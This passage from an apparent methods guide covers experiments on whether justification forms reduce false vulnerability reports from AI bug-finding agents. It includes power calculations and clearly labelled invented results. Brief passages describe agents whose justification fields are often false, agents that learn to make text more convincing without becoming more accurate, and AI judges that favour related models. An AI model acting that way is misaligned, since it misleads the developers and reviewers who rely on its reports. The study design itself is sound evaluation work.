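Suppose that the false-report rate is 20% with the placebo form, and the team wants to detect a fall to 12%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of findings needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80%. This gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1056) / 0.0064, or about 326.

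Experiments must be larger when the agents tested have lower false-report rates to begin with. These rates ranged from 5.5% to 34.5% in Galea Curmi and Wilde's main comparison. The table shows how large an experiment must be to detect a 40% relative fall from different starting rates.

| Rate without the requirement | Rate with it | Findings per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 34.5% | 20.7% | 161 |
| 20% | 12% | 326 |
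| 5.5% | 3.3% | about 1,360 |

These numbers assume that the findings are independent. But an agent that misunderstands one library may report five false problems for the same reason. The required number then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of findings per target and ρ is how strongly findings on the same target resemble each other. With eight findings per target and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, and the team needs about 554 findings per condition from about 70 targets. Testing all conditions on the same targets offsets part of this increase, because a difficult target then affects every condition.

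The analysis also has to account for this clustering. *AuraForge* (2026) computes its error ranges by repeatedly resampling whole tasks instead of single results. Duplicate findings of one bug should count once per run. Each run also needs repeating, because an average run in Galea Curmi and Wilde's data found only 68% to 91% of what the same model found in two runs.

The team should decide in advance that its main comparison is between the justification form and the placebo form, both completed before the verdict. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri made seven comparisons with 40 or 49 vulnerabilities each, and only one remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. GPT-5.5's measured recall on the 40 code changes was 52.5%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 37.5% to 67.1%.

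Recall needs its own calculation, because failing to detect a loss doesn't show that there was none. Suppose that, out of 265 bugs, the agent finds 20 only with the justification form and 30 only with the placebo form. Recall is then 3.8 percentage points lower with the justification form, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 1.4. A team that had decided to accept a loss of at most 5 points couldn't yet recommend the form.

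### A lower rate from reporting less

The following results are invented. The targets contain 400 known bugs, and for simplicity every confirmed finding is one of them. All forms come before the verdict.

| Condition | Reports | Confirmed | False | False-report rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 400 | 320 | 80 | 20% | 80% |
| Free explanation | 390 | 312 | 78 | 20% | 78% |
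| Placebo form | 260 | 228 | 32 | 12% | 57% |
| Justification form | 250 | 220 | 30 | 12% | 55% |
| Verdict only, 250 most confident findings | 250 | 219 | 31 | 12% | 55% |

The false-report rate falls from 20% to 12% with the justification form, and a simple test gives a p-value below 0.01. It falls just as much with the placebo form, so the demand for evidence adds nothing.

For the last row, the researchers took the verdict-only reports and kept the 250 findings in which the agent had the most confidence. The result is almost the same as with the justification form, so the fall came from the agent leaving out findings it was less sure of. The form did not help it tell real problems from false ones. Compared with verdict only, the form removed 50 false reports and 100 real ones. A company that wants this trade-off can get it without a form by setting a confidence threshold.

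### Correct verdicts with false fields

In a second invented experiment with the same 400 bugs, the justification form works better.

| | Placebo form, before | Justification form, before | Justification form, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 395 | 355 | 395 |
| False-report rate | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Recall | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| Exploit path true | n/a | 72% | 70% |
| Preconditions true and complete | n/a | 45% | 45% |
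| Impact true | n/a | 51% | 49% |
| All three fields true | n/a | 30% | 30% |

(The last four rows cover confirmed findings only.)

Here, the form removes nearly half of the false reports and hardly any real ones, but only when the agent fills it in before the verdict. This is what the filtering hypothesis predicts. The fields are equally unreliable in both versions, and 70% of the confirmed findings have at least one false field.

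How much this matters depends on who reads the report. A company that tests every finding in a sandbox gains from the lower false-report rate and can ignore the fields. A developer who repairs the code from the stated path would be misled in 28% of cases, and a manager who ranks the work by stated impact would be misled in about half. The team might have told both the developer and the manager to trust the form if it had only the first three rows.

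The errors also tend to occur together. If the three fields were wrong independently, about 17% of the findings (0.72 × 0.45 × 0.51) would have all three right, instead of the observed 30%. A reviewer who finds one false field therefore has reason to check the others more carefully.

### What could go wrong

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used model names without dates, so the provider could have updated a model between runs. Running the conditions in random order spreads such a change across them, and repeating some verdict-only runs at the end would reveal it. Results also go out of date quickly, and a form that helps one model may not help the next. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the bugs and GPT-6 Sol found 76.2% with the same software and settings.

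Labels can be wrong too. Zhang and Chen's agent re-examined 35,849 functions that three widely used datasets label as vulnerable. It confirmed 57.2% of the labels, rejected 19.0% and could not settle the rest. One cause of wrong labels is that these datasets often mark every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable. For example, a fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, but only one had the bug. The changes to the other three only added debugging messages.

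Such errors make real effects harder to detect. If reviewers or labels are wrong about 10% of true findings and 10% of false ones, actual rates of 20% and 12% are measured as 26% and 19.6%. Detecting this smaller gap takes about 670 findings per condition, twice as many as before.

A model used as a judge may favour output from related models. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used GPT-5.5 both as an agent and as the judge, and did not measure this bias. Yang and colleagues compared two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports, but both are Anthropic models and may share the same bias. It would be safer to use a judge from a company whose models aren't in the test, have people check a random sample of its verdicts, and plant known errors to see whether the judge catches them.

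Finally, developers may train agents on the form. The agents' text could then become more convincing without becoming more accurate, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The false-report rate alone might not reveal this, but field truth would. The team could also keep a second form unpublished, with the same demands in different words. If the benefit disappears with the new wording, the agent has learned to fill in the first form rather than to check its findings.

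### A version for a small team

A company with one scanner and two reviewers can't collect thousands of findings, but it can start with reports it already has. The reviewers pick 50 confirmed findings at random and mark each field as true, false or impossible to check. If half of the impact fields turn out to be true, the share across all the company's confirmed findings is probably between 36% and 64%. That is precise enough to decide whether developers should rely on the field.

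A small experiment could come next:

1. Choose 20 bugs that the team has fixed, and save the code from just before and just after each fix.
2. Run the scanner on all 40 versions with the justification form and with a placebo form, twice each and in random order. Both forms come before the verdict.
3. Have a colleague remove everything except the location and the claim, and mix the findings together.
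4. Let a reviewer judge them, then show the remaining text and record any change of verdict.
5. Count the bugs found, the old bugs reported in repaired code, and the minutes spent.
6. Check 20 of the candidates that the agent examined and dropped, if the scanner keeps a log of them.

With 100 findings per form, the test would reliably detect only a large fall in the false-report rate, such as from 20% to about 7%. A smaller difference could easily be chance. The team can add new bugs to the test as it fixes them and combine the results, as long as it keeps the model and the forms unchanged.
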